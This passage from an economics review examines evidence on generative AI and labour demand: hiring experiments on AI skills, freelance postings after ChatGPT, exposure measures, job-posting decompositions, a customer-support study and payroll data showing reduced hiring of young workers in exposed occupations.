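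The overall result does not rule out a useful benefit from AI skills, because if about a tenth of applications led to a callback, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about five percentage points or more. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every employer will pay a fifth more for AI skills. The large premiums in postings come from employers who asked for the skills, and most of the jobs in the experiment may have offered little opportunity to use them.

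Four years later, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, found a clear preference for AI skills. In August and September 2025, they showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked which candidate in each pair they would invite to an interview. Two equally good candidates should each be chosen half the time. Mentioning AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

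The benefit was largest for software engineers, whose chances reached about 72 percent with an online certificate. It was close to zero for graphic designers who only listed AI skills. Among recruiters for graphic design jobs, 44 percent expressed negative views of AI skills, compared with 22 percent for software engineers. The selection of workers cannot explain why the benefit of AI skills varied by occupation. However, the engineers' CVs mentioned skills such as building applications with language models, while the designers' mentioned image generators, so these results do not compare the same skill in different jobs.

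AI skills also partly offset the disadvantage of being older. Software engineers of about 60 without AI skills won only 38 percent of comparisons with candidates of about 32. With a certificate from a company or university, they won nearly half. For office assistants with less education, Stephany and colleagues report that a university certificate worked significantly better than simply claiming the skills. Their coefficients do not support this: 1.02 for the certificate and 0.93 for the claim, each with a standard error of 0.14.

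The two experiments differ in date, in the skills they tested and in what they asked of employers, so the contrast does not show that demand for AI skills grew between 2021 and 2025. Recruiters in the survey had to choose one candidate from each pair, so a slight preference was enough to decide the choice. A real employer can reject both candidates or never read the second page of a CV. The recruiters also faced no consequences for choosing badly. And where the candidates were otherwise equal, only one CV had the additional skills, so any relevant addition might have produced some of the benefit.

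A preference for AI skills at the interview stage also does not imply higher pay. Recruiters in the survey valued AI skills that candidates merely claimed almost as much as certified ones, and anyone can easily add such a claim to a CV. Once most applicants have done so, an employer can require AI skills without paying more for them.

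## Freelance work and job postings after ChatGPT

Firms usually choose whether and when to adopt AI, so a firm that hires differently afterwards might have done so anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT free to everyone at once on 30 November 2022, which gave economists a clearer test of AI's effects. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), a study of a large freelancing platform, treats the release as a shock from outside the labour market because it was sudden and few people expected ChatGPT's success.

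Because ChatGPT was released on a known date, economists can compare how demand changed afterwards for work it could do and work it could not. The first version could write a product description but could not draw a logo. If client requests for both had been growing at a similar rate, and requests for descriptions then fell while requests for logos kept growing, ChatGPT would be the likely reason. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that demand for the two kinds of work would have kept moving in parallel without ChatGPT. Researchers can check whether demand moved in parallel before the release, but not whether it would have continued to do so.

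### Writing, programming and design

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, applied the method to more than 3 million projects that clients posted on a freelancing platform between September 2021 and August 2023. They used the skills listed in each posting to form 116 clusters, and sorted the clusters into three groups:

- **Substitutable** (12 clusters): a person without expertise could do the work about as well with a language model. Nearly all of it is writing and translation.
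- **Complementary** (59 clusters): a non-expert could not do the work well, but an expert could do it in half the time or less. This group includes most programming.
- **Unaffected** (45 clusters): a language model would save an expert less than half the time. This group includes graphic design.

"Complementary" here means only that AI makes the freelancer faster. The definition doesn't include higher demand from clients, so the study can test whether demand rises.

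Two of the researchers first labelled the clusters by hand. They used the labels they were sure of to develop instructions for the language model GPT-4o, which then labelled all the clusters. They overruled it where they disagreed. They considered only what language models could do in November 2022, but they did the labelling in 2024, after other studies had reported falling demand for freelance writing, which could have influenced their decisions on borderline cases.

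They then estimated, for each cluster and week,

log(postings) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂S + γA + δ₁(C × A) + δ₂(S × A)

C equals 1 for complementary clusters, S equals 1 for substitutable ones, and A equals 1 from the week of the release. They estimated the change in unaffected work, γ, at 0.16. The additional change was −0.05 (standard error 0.05) for complementary clusters, δ₁, and −0.28 (standard error 0.09) for substitutable ones, δ₂. The coefficients imply the following percentage changes:

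| | Change in postings after the release | Change relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | +17% | – |
| Complementary | +12% | −5% |
| Substitutable | −11% | −24% |

Teutloff and colleagues calculate a 7 percent fall in substitutable postings by subtracting a 24 percent decrease from a 17 percent increase. Because percentage changes compound, the fall is actually about 11 percent (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89).

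The result for substitutable work fits the task model well. The three groups had moved almost in parallel before ChatGPT's release, and when the researchers tested a false release date of May 2022, they found no effect. The result for complementary work is disappointing for anyone who expects AI to raise demand for the skills it assists, because experts who could now work twice as fast did not gain more projects than freelancers whom AI barely helped.

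That average covers very different changes. Demand for people who build AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled relative to unaffected work, and demand for machine learning grew by 24 percent according to the abstract, or 29 percent according to the results. Within programming, demand fell most for work with JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of websites. Chatbot developers gained because better language models made chatbots worth buying. This is complementarity in demand, but it benefits people who build AI systems. It is not evidence that a web developer gains by using one.

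Among the substitutable clusters, demand fell by 59 percent for "About us" pages, 52 percent for real estate texts, 23 percent for translation between Western European languages, and 20 percent for blog posts. Demand for translation from less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew fell less, as expected given that the models were worse at them. Teutloff and colleagues advise caution about single clusters because some were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT's release.

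### Short projects and inexperienced freelancers

The fall in substitutable work came mainly from small projects. Postings for work of up to three weeks fell by 25 percent relative to unaffected work. The estimated falls for longer projects were between 6 and 13 percent, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. A short project is often a single task, such as one translation, that a client can give to a machine instead of posting. A project of several months usually combines tasks, some of which still need a person.

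Clients also state how experienced a freelancer they want. Teutloff and colleagues report that demand for novices declined in complementary work, though their coefficients support only a weaker claim. They suggest that firms' junior staff had begun to do more with AI, leaving less work to send to freelancers.

| Experience requested | Unaffected | Complementary | Substitutable |
|---|---|---|---|
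| Novice | +34% | +14% | +11% |
| Intermediate | +14% | +11% | −14% |
| Veteran | +19% | +14% | −12% |

Within complementary work, postings for novices grew as fast as postings for veterans. They declined only relative to unaffected work, where postings for novices grew by a third. AI may have prevented a similar rise in complementary work, or clients may have sought cheap beginners in fields such as design for unrelated reasons. The posting data cannot distinguish these explanations, and payroll records are a better source on what happened to young workers.

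### Fewer projects, and what the remaining ones pay

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found a fall of similar size. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21 percent relative to postings for jobs that require manual skills. Their data cover 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

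Demirci and colleagues class coding as prone to automation, while Teutloff and colleagues count most of it as complementary. Both classifications were reasonable in 2022, when a language model could write a short script but a client who could not program would have struggled to use it. But the finding that demand for complementary skills held up depends on how coding is classified.

Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid. Autor and Thompson expect this pattern when automation removes the easier tasks, but it could also arise merely because clients stopped posting simple, cheap projects.

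Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. People who depend on this kind of work can therefore earn less even when postings pay more.

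The 2 percent figure is probably much too low. Most freelancers get no new job in a typical month, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which makes percentages unreliable here, as it did in the studies of exposed workplaces. They also found that the chance of getting any job in a month fell by about a tenth, and that those who did get work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these imply a fall of roughly 14 percent, which is closer to the other studies. This may still be too low, because they collected the profiles in April 2023 and missed anyone who had closed their account by then.

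Image generators provide a second test with a different date and different workers. DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022 and Midjourney in July. Hui and colleagues found that jobs and earnings in design and image editing then fell by almost the same percentages as writing jobs and earnings did after ChatGPT, and Demirci and colleagues found 17 percent fewer postings for image creation. It is unlikely that events unrelated to AI happened to reduce demand for designers and then, half a year later, for writers.

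On Upwork, freelancers with higher past earnings lost at least as much work as others, and by some measures more. One possible explanation is that AI helped weaker writers produce acceptable text, so clients had less reason to pay extra for better writers. Another is that the best freelancers kept their prices high when a cheap alternative appeared. Hui and colleagues could not tell which freelancers used AI, so they could not test either explanation.

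*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, shows how a freelancer can both benefit from AI and lose work to it. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 13 were in both groups. One website builder no longer writes 40 percent of her code herself. A graphic designer said that AI can make a logo in 15 minutes that used to take three to five days, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result. Thirty interviews cannot measure demand, but they show how quickly findings about which work AI affects can go out of date, since the study of ChatGPT's first version put graphic design in the unaffected group.

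### From freelance projects to ordinary jobs

Substitution is unusually easy to detect on freelance platforms because a client who switches to ChatGPT can stop posting projects without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article on the Upwork study, the researchers point out that ordinary employment contracts are rigid and that most jobs also involve meetings, e-mail and dealing with clients. In the period they studied, AI could do some of those tasks but not the whole job.

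The freelance studies are therefore strong evidence that language models replaced people in certain tasks, but weak evidence about how many employees will lose their jobs. Their percentages cannot be applied directly to employees, because when a tool takes over a quarter of an employee's tasks, the employer might cut a quarter of the staff, give everyone more of the remaining tasks, or sell more at a lower price. A freelance posting contains little besides the task itself, so it cannot show which of these an employer would choose. The platforms also draw many workers from countries such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines, so their losses would not appear in American employment figures.

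### Scoring exposure to generative AI

To look for effects on ordinary vacancies, economists first need to know which jobs the technology could affect. The most widely used method comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated the tasks in the O*NET database. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. There are three labels:

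- **E0**: no such saving is possible.
- **E1**: an ordinary chatbot is enough.
- **E2**: the saving would require additional software built on the model, for example to search a company's files.

A common measure of a job's exposure is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that such measures ignore the costs, laws and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt a tool.

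Other measures are based on what people do with AI. Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks, and gives a task a higher score if AI could do most of it, if it appears in the conversations, and if people mostly delegate it to the model instead of working on it together. Exposure looks much lower by this measure. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) finds that 40 percent of American workers are in occupations with no exposure, and fewer than 10 percent are in occupations that score 0.4 or more. However, conversations with one company's model may not represent how people use AI in general.

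Both methods give every job in an occupation the same score. They also add up tasks as if they were independent, which matters if one remaining task can delay the others.

### What nine million job postings contain

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored individual job postings, so their measure can change when employers change what they ask for. They grouped 188 million US postings that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025 by occupation, industry and seniority. They then sampled 5 percent of each group in every half-year, for a total of 9.4 million postings.

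One language model read each posting and listed three to ten tasks. A second model labelled each task E0, E1 or E2. Tasks that needed a specialised skill counted twice as much as tasks that needed a common one. For example, a senior technical consultant who builds web applications and AI agents scored 0.87, while a shop assistant scored less than 0.1 because only monitoring stock had any exposure.

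The average posting scored 0.40. The average reached a peak of 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. Because the scoring applied the same standard to postings from every year, better AI tools cannot have moved the average, only changes in the postings themselves. The changes are small. Between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, average exposure fell from 0.404 to 0.389. (Wang and colleagues are not consistent about the recovery, since they write elsewhere that exposure declined until the end of the sample.)

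### Hiring shifts and rewritten jobs

Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because the jobs they advertise contain fewer exposed tasks. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues compared each quarter with 2021:

change in average exposure = Σ (w₁ − w₀) E₀ + Σ w₀ (E₁ − E₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

Here w is a job's share of all postings, E is its exposure, 0 stands for 2021 and 1 for the later quarter. The sums run over all combinations of occupation, industry and seniority.

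An invented economy with two jobs shows how the calculation works.

| | Share of postings, 2021 | Share later | Exposure, 2021 | Exposure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing writer | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Nurse | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The fall has three parts:

- **Hiring shift**: if only the shares had changed, exposure would have changed by −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.06.
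- **Rewritten jobs**: if only the content of the jobs had changed, it would have changed by 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05.
- **Interaction**: these add up to −0.11, which is too much, because employers rewrote the writers' job but also advertised it less often. The correction is −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01.

Wang and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the change from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to hiring shifts, 39.5 percent to rewritten jobs and 8.5 percent to the interaction. They calculated these shares from the size of each part, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. In the example, the same method gives 50, 42 and 8 percent, although the hiring shift equals 60 percent of the net fall. The published figures are therefore a good guide to the relative importance of the two main parts, but they are not shares of the net decline.

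If the estimate for rewritten jobs is right, studies that give each occupation a fixed score miss a large part of the adjustment. A firm that still advertises for a marketing writer may now want someone to interview customers and approve drafts. The task model predicts this kind of change, but the estimate may also include changes with other causes. If large companies post fewer vacancies for marketing writers and small agencies post more, the average content of the job changes even if no employer rewrites it. Employers may also have started using AI to write their advertisements, in which case the description changed more than the job did, as in the Chinese study of job postings.

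The shares due to hiring shifts and rewriting varied with seniority. Among senior jobs, hiring shifts made up 71 percent of the change and rewriting 24 percent. Among junior jobs, the shares were 60 and 18 percent, with an unusually large interaction. Rewriting had its largest share in the intermediate group, at 45 percent. But that group, which contains 87 percent of the sample, mixes seniority levels because Lightcast puts a posting there whenever the text gives no clear sign of seniority.

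### Did AI cause the fall?

AI does not easily explain the timing. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and hiring for senior jobs began to move away from exposed work in the second quarter of that year, when the Federal Reserve had just begun to raise interest rates sharply. Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet, who point out that exposed jobs are concentrated in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates. Higher rates could therefore have reduced average exposure even if no employer had used AI.

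To allow for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each sector. The hiring shift shrank but did not disappear, and the estimate for rewritten jobs hardly changed. Interest rates can still affect occupations within a sector differently, since a bank that expects less business may stop hiring analysts before it stops hiring cashiers. Other changes also contributed to the hiring shift. Remote jobs, which are much more exposed than others, fell from 6.1 to 5.1 percent of postings, and some of that decline may have come from employers calling staff back to the office.

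Changes to the tasks within jobs are more consistent with an effect of AI. These changes were close to zero until the third quarter of 2023, when versions of ChatGPT designed for companies were becoming available, and then grew. Wang and colleagues do not treat this as proof that AI caused the changes, but higher interest rates would more plausibly reduce hiring than change the tasks within a job.

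### Automation and augmentation in ordinary vacancies

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, separated jobs that AI might replace from jobs that it might assist, which a single exposure score cannot do. Employers reduced their demand for labour and the skills they required in jobs made up of structured cognitive tasks that AI can automate, while demand and the complexity of the required skills rose in jobs that involve collaboration between people and AI. According to *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article on the study that SUFE, a Shanghai university, republished, the data cover nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, and the largest reductions were in finance and technology.

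The job-posting results are closer to the task model's prediction than the freelance results, in which complementary work gained nothing on average. Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that lower demand and easier entry should both reduce pay in jobs open to automation, while higher demand and harder entry should raise it in complementary jobs. Job postings alone cannot confirm these effects on pay.

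On the freelance platform, by contrast, the writing and coding jobs that remained became more complex. The difference may come from how each market bundles tasks. A freelance client can stop posting the easy projects, which leaves only the hard ones. An employer often keeps the whole job and uses AI for parts of it, which may include those that used to require the most training.

Evidence from Europe is more favourable to workers in occupations exposed to AI. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, found that job advertisements in these occupations increased. Employers more often asked for judgment, decision-making and leadership together with AI and data skills, while the range of skills within each job narrowed.

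### Texas, New York and the date of the break

In September 2026, Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reported in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that AI had reduced vacancies in Texas. Using Lightcast postings and Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI, they compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump across the technology sector could not explain the result. When the share of automatable tasks was 10 percentage points higher, an occupation's postings had fallen by 5 percent relative to other occupations by the end of 2023, and by about 8 percent by early 2025. A difference of 10 points is large, since people use Claude to automate only about 5 percent of the tasks of medical records technicians, for example.

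The decline came from existing firms rather than from new firms that needed fewer people. Existing firms with more exposed jobs cut their postings by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026 and moved their remaining vacancies towards less automatable work. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. These totals are less certain than the comparison between occupations, which cannot detect an effect that all jobs share. If firms spent their savings from AI on hiring people for less exposed jobs, the true loss is smaller than these estimates.

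The New York Fed had reached a different conclusion in May 2026, using national job-postings data from the same company and the same measure of exposure. It also found a relative decline in postings for exposed occupations, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release, showed no clear break afterwards and levelled off after 2023. Postings for junior and senior positions in these occupations moved broadly together. Location does not explain the disagreement, because Dodini and Smith got similar results for the whole country.

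The results might differ because the New York analysis compares exposed occupations with all others, so it includes industry-wide booms and slumps, which the Dallas analysis removes. But occupations within an industry can have their own booms. Technology firms hired many programmers during the pandemic, and some of the later decline could be a return to normal. If exposed occupations were already losing ground within their industries before November 2022, the 8 percent estimate attributes too much to AI. The parallel trends that make the freelance results convincing are much harder to establish for ordinary vacancies.

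Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, combined Lightcast data with a Census Bureau survey of businesses to test whether firms that use AI advertise fewer jobs. They found no reduction in total postings in industries or firms that had adopted more AI, and concluded that AI did not contribute even modestly to the national slowdown in hiring. This does not directly contradict the Dallas result, because adoption and exposure are different measures, as the earlier studies of firms showed. Liu and Webber also counted all of a firm's postings together, so a firm that advertised for five fewer editors and five more salespeople would show no change.

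## Beginners and experienced workers: a support centre, payrolls and registers

Experience is also a skill, because it lets workers do things that beginners cannot. Job postings provide little evidence of how AI affects the value of experience. Studies inside companies find that AI helps beginners most, yet US payroll records show young workers falling behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, because making beginners more productive does not always make a firm want more of them.

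### What AI did for new support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a US software company. The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, and agents could edit or ignore them. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers.

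The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Licences were limited and only two people gave the training, so colleagues on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in agents' output after they got access with the change among agents who did not have it yet. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent, from an average of about two. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small pilot with randomly chosen agents gave similar results.

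The gains varied widely with skill and experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour, while the best and most experienced sped up only slightly, if at all, and gave slightly worse service. Agents with two months in the job and access to the tool did as well as agents with more than six months and no access. During software outages, agents who had used the tool still did better than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something from it as well as getting answers.

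*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers' ratings improved most for agents who had started with low ratings. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers had to try again to get their problem solved.

### A complement to beginners, a substitute for experience

Suppose an agent can resolve h issues an hour without AI, the best agents can resolve H, and AI closes a share a of the gap between them. Output per hour is then

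y = h + a(H − h)

Raising a adds most to the output of beginners, whose h is low, and nothing to that of the best agents. AI complements beginners' labour because they produce more in each hour of work. But with AI, an extra unit of know-how adds only 1 − a to output, and the cross-derivative ∂²y/∂h∂a is −1, so AI and experience are substitutes in production. If a beginner resolves two issues an hour, an expert resolves three and a is 0.6, the beginner's output rises to 2.6 and the value of the expert's extra experience falls from one issue an hour to 0.4.

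Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, use a different formula, in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. They reason that a novice and an expert who ask a model for a draft get the same draft. They treat the support-centre results as evidence for this, but the results fit the formula poorly. For an agent who resolves 1.7 issues an hour, a 30 percent gain is about half an issue. The same half issue would be a 17 percent gain for an agent who resolves three, yet the best agents gained almost nothing. This matters for pay because Chen and Meng's formula leaves experts' lead over beginners in issues resolved per hour unchanged, while a tool that raises beginners' output more than experts' reduces that lead.

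Neither formula necessarily applies to harder work. Chen and Meng expect AI to amplify experienced people's judgment in tasks such as complex legal strategy and medical diagnosis, where a beginner may not notice the AI's mistakes.

### Why firms may still hire fewer beginners

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did not observe wages, the company's total demand for labour or the kind of people it hired. A hypothetical support centre shows why AI could increase or reduce hiring. It has 60 experienced agents who each resolve three issues an hour and 60 beginners who each resolve two, for a total of 300. If AI raises each beginner's output to 2.6 issues an hour and the total stays the same, the centre needs only about 46 beginners. The workload would have to grow by 12 percent to keep all 60 busy.

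The centre can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave. In the real support centre, new agents also quit less often once they had the tool. This benefits them but leaves fewer openings for the next applicants.

But the same gain also makes beginners cheaper for each issue they resolve. If a beginner costs $20 an hour and an experienced agent $28, resolving an issue costs $10 with a beginner and $9.33 with an experienced agent. AI lowers the beginner's cost to $7.69, so the centre should replace experienced agents who leave with beginners. Higher productivity among beginners can therefore explain why a firm hires fewer people for a while, but it does not easily explain a lasting shift from younger to older workers.

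Such a shift is easier to explain if AI does the tasks that firms used to give beginners, such as looking things up, writing first drafts and coding simple functions. These tasks rely mostly on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. An experienced employee can then give them to a machine instead of a junior colleague. In this account, experience keeps its value because much of the knowledge gained from it is tacit and hard for a machine to acquire.

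That seems to contradict the support-centre study, in which AI passed on the kind of know-how that agents normally pick up with practice. A possible explanation is that support agents work in writing, so the company had records of how its best agents calmed customers and diagnosed faults, and a model could learn from them. Few firms have such records of how a good manager runs a meeting or a surgeon decides when to stop operating. If so, experience keeps more of its value in jobs where less of the work is recorded in writing.

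### Young workers on US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. It ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure to language models and divides them into fifths.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10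 percent.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample. Young people lost or left their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed, so the gap came from reduced hiring.

Pay hardly changed. Starting salaries for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure, and among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew only slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and younger workers. Falling employment with steady pay suggests that demand for workers fell and wages were slow to respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention that AI may have removed expert tasks from some jobs and simple ones from others, with opposite effects on pay. Their data covered only base pay, which leaves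 out the bonuses and shares that make up a large part of earnings in many exposed occupations.

If anything, starting pay for older new hires rose a little faster in exposed jobs. These figures do not suggest that experience has lost value, even though the support-centre results might lead one to expect it.

### Automating and complementary uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated uses of AI that replace work from uses that help with it, using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, in which each use is classified as automating a task or working on it with the user. They estimated how employment growth varied with each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, with standard errors in parentheses.

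| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 (1.8) | +1.6 (2.1) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 (1.3) | +1.0 (1.9) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (1.0) | +2.4 (1.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (0.9) | +1.5 (0.8) |

Automating use is associated with much lower employment growth among the youngest workers, and the association weakens with age. This is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because a general slump in office work would not obviously vary with how people use Claude. Newer usage data give a similar result for automation. The evidence that complementary use helps young workers is weaker, because their coefficient for it is indistinguishable from zero in the table and slightly negative in the newer data.

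Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the explanation based on codified knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on such knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. But the measure of codified knowledge depends largely on how much schooling a job requires, and its link with young workers' employment is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. The link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remains significant with the same control.

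### Interest rates, degrees and the pandemic

Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose argument about interest rates also came up in the debate on job postings, call the AI explanation flawed in a working paper for the think tank EIG (2026). Other economists point to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire people who need training. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed.

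| Controls | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) |

Controlling for interest rates changes almost nothing, but this is a weak test. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office jobs. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

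Remote work explains little of the gap in the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that it explained much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payrolls, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the disagreement seems to come from the data rather than the method.

Education is harder to dismiss, because controlling for it cuts the estimate in half. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the control may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at what people learn in college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the true figure may lie between the two estimates. In their favour, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree,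 and there it extends to workers up to age 30.

The decline also began two years before ChatGPT appeared. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, reversed the pandemic rise. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which took exposed jobs below their earlier position. Still, the early start makes it hard to say how much of the later fall AI caused. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, describes other studies in the United States and Britain that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, also beginning in 2022.

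Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people of every age, including in unexposed jobs. This slowdown hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. It could also hurt young people in exposed occupations especially badly, because more of those jobs require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. The result for 18- to 21-year-olds is noisier because it includes fewer workers.

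### How far the payroll figures apply

ADP's sample contains many large firms and a larger share of exposed jobs than the US economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise.

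The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeded 20 points in both. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll findings are therefore more convincing for office jobs in business than for all young Americans, so the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

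Comparisons within firms are also less stable. They point in the same direction, but their precision varies between samples. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in a summary of their findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that these estimates became more sensitive after they improved their data processing. They say they "cannot yet answer" whether AI is causing the changes.

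### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

If AI reduces the hiring of beginners, the reduction should be larger at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark by linking a survey about chatbots to official records of pay, hours and jobs. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey in late 2024. They worked in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching.

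Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains in productivity.

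The work had changed more than the pay. About 8 percent of users at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots said the tools had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 percent at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought them or trained staff to use them. Some of these tasks involved drafting with AI, but many involved checking its output or fitting it into existing procedures. Teachers, for example, including some who had never used a chatbot, had to detect homework that students had written with AI.

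Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often IT support or office work. People who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers. This fits the idea that AI can replace some of the experience a new job requires, although people planning a career change may be quicker to try new tools.

Young people's employment had also fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut more young staff or hired fewer of them than other workplaces. This is the most direct evidence against attributing the decline to AI.

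This evidence is not conclusive. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 percent of workers had used one at work, so the comparison is between more use and less use. A firm that expects AI to do junior work next year may also stop hiring before it adopts any AI, and would then count as a firm without it. Finally, the data end in December 2024, but the American gap kept widening until mid-2026, as AI systems became better at completing whole tasks on their own.

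According to the review in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), evidence from other countries is also mixed. Lodefalk and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in exposed Swedish occupations. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link for workers aged 20 to 29, but it was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. Ando and colleagues studied job postings in 110 economies and found that vacancies in exposed occupations had declined relative to others since ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

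### AI or a junior employee?

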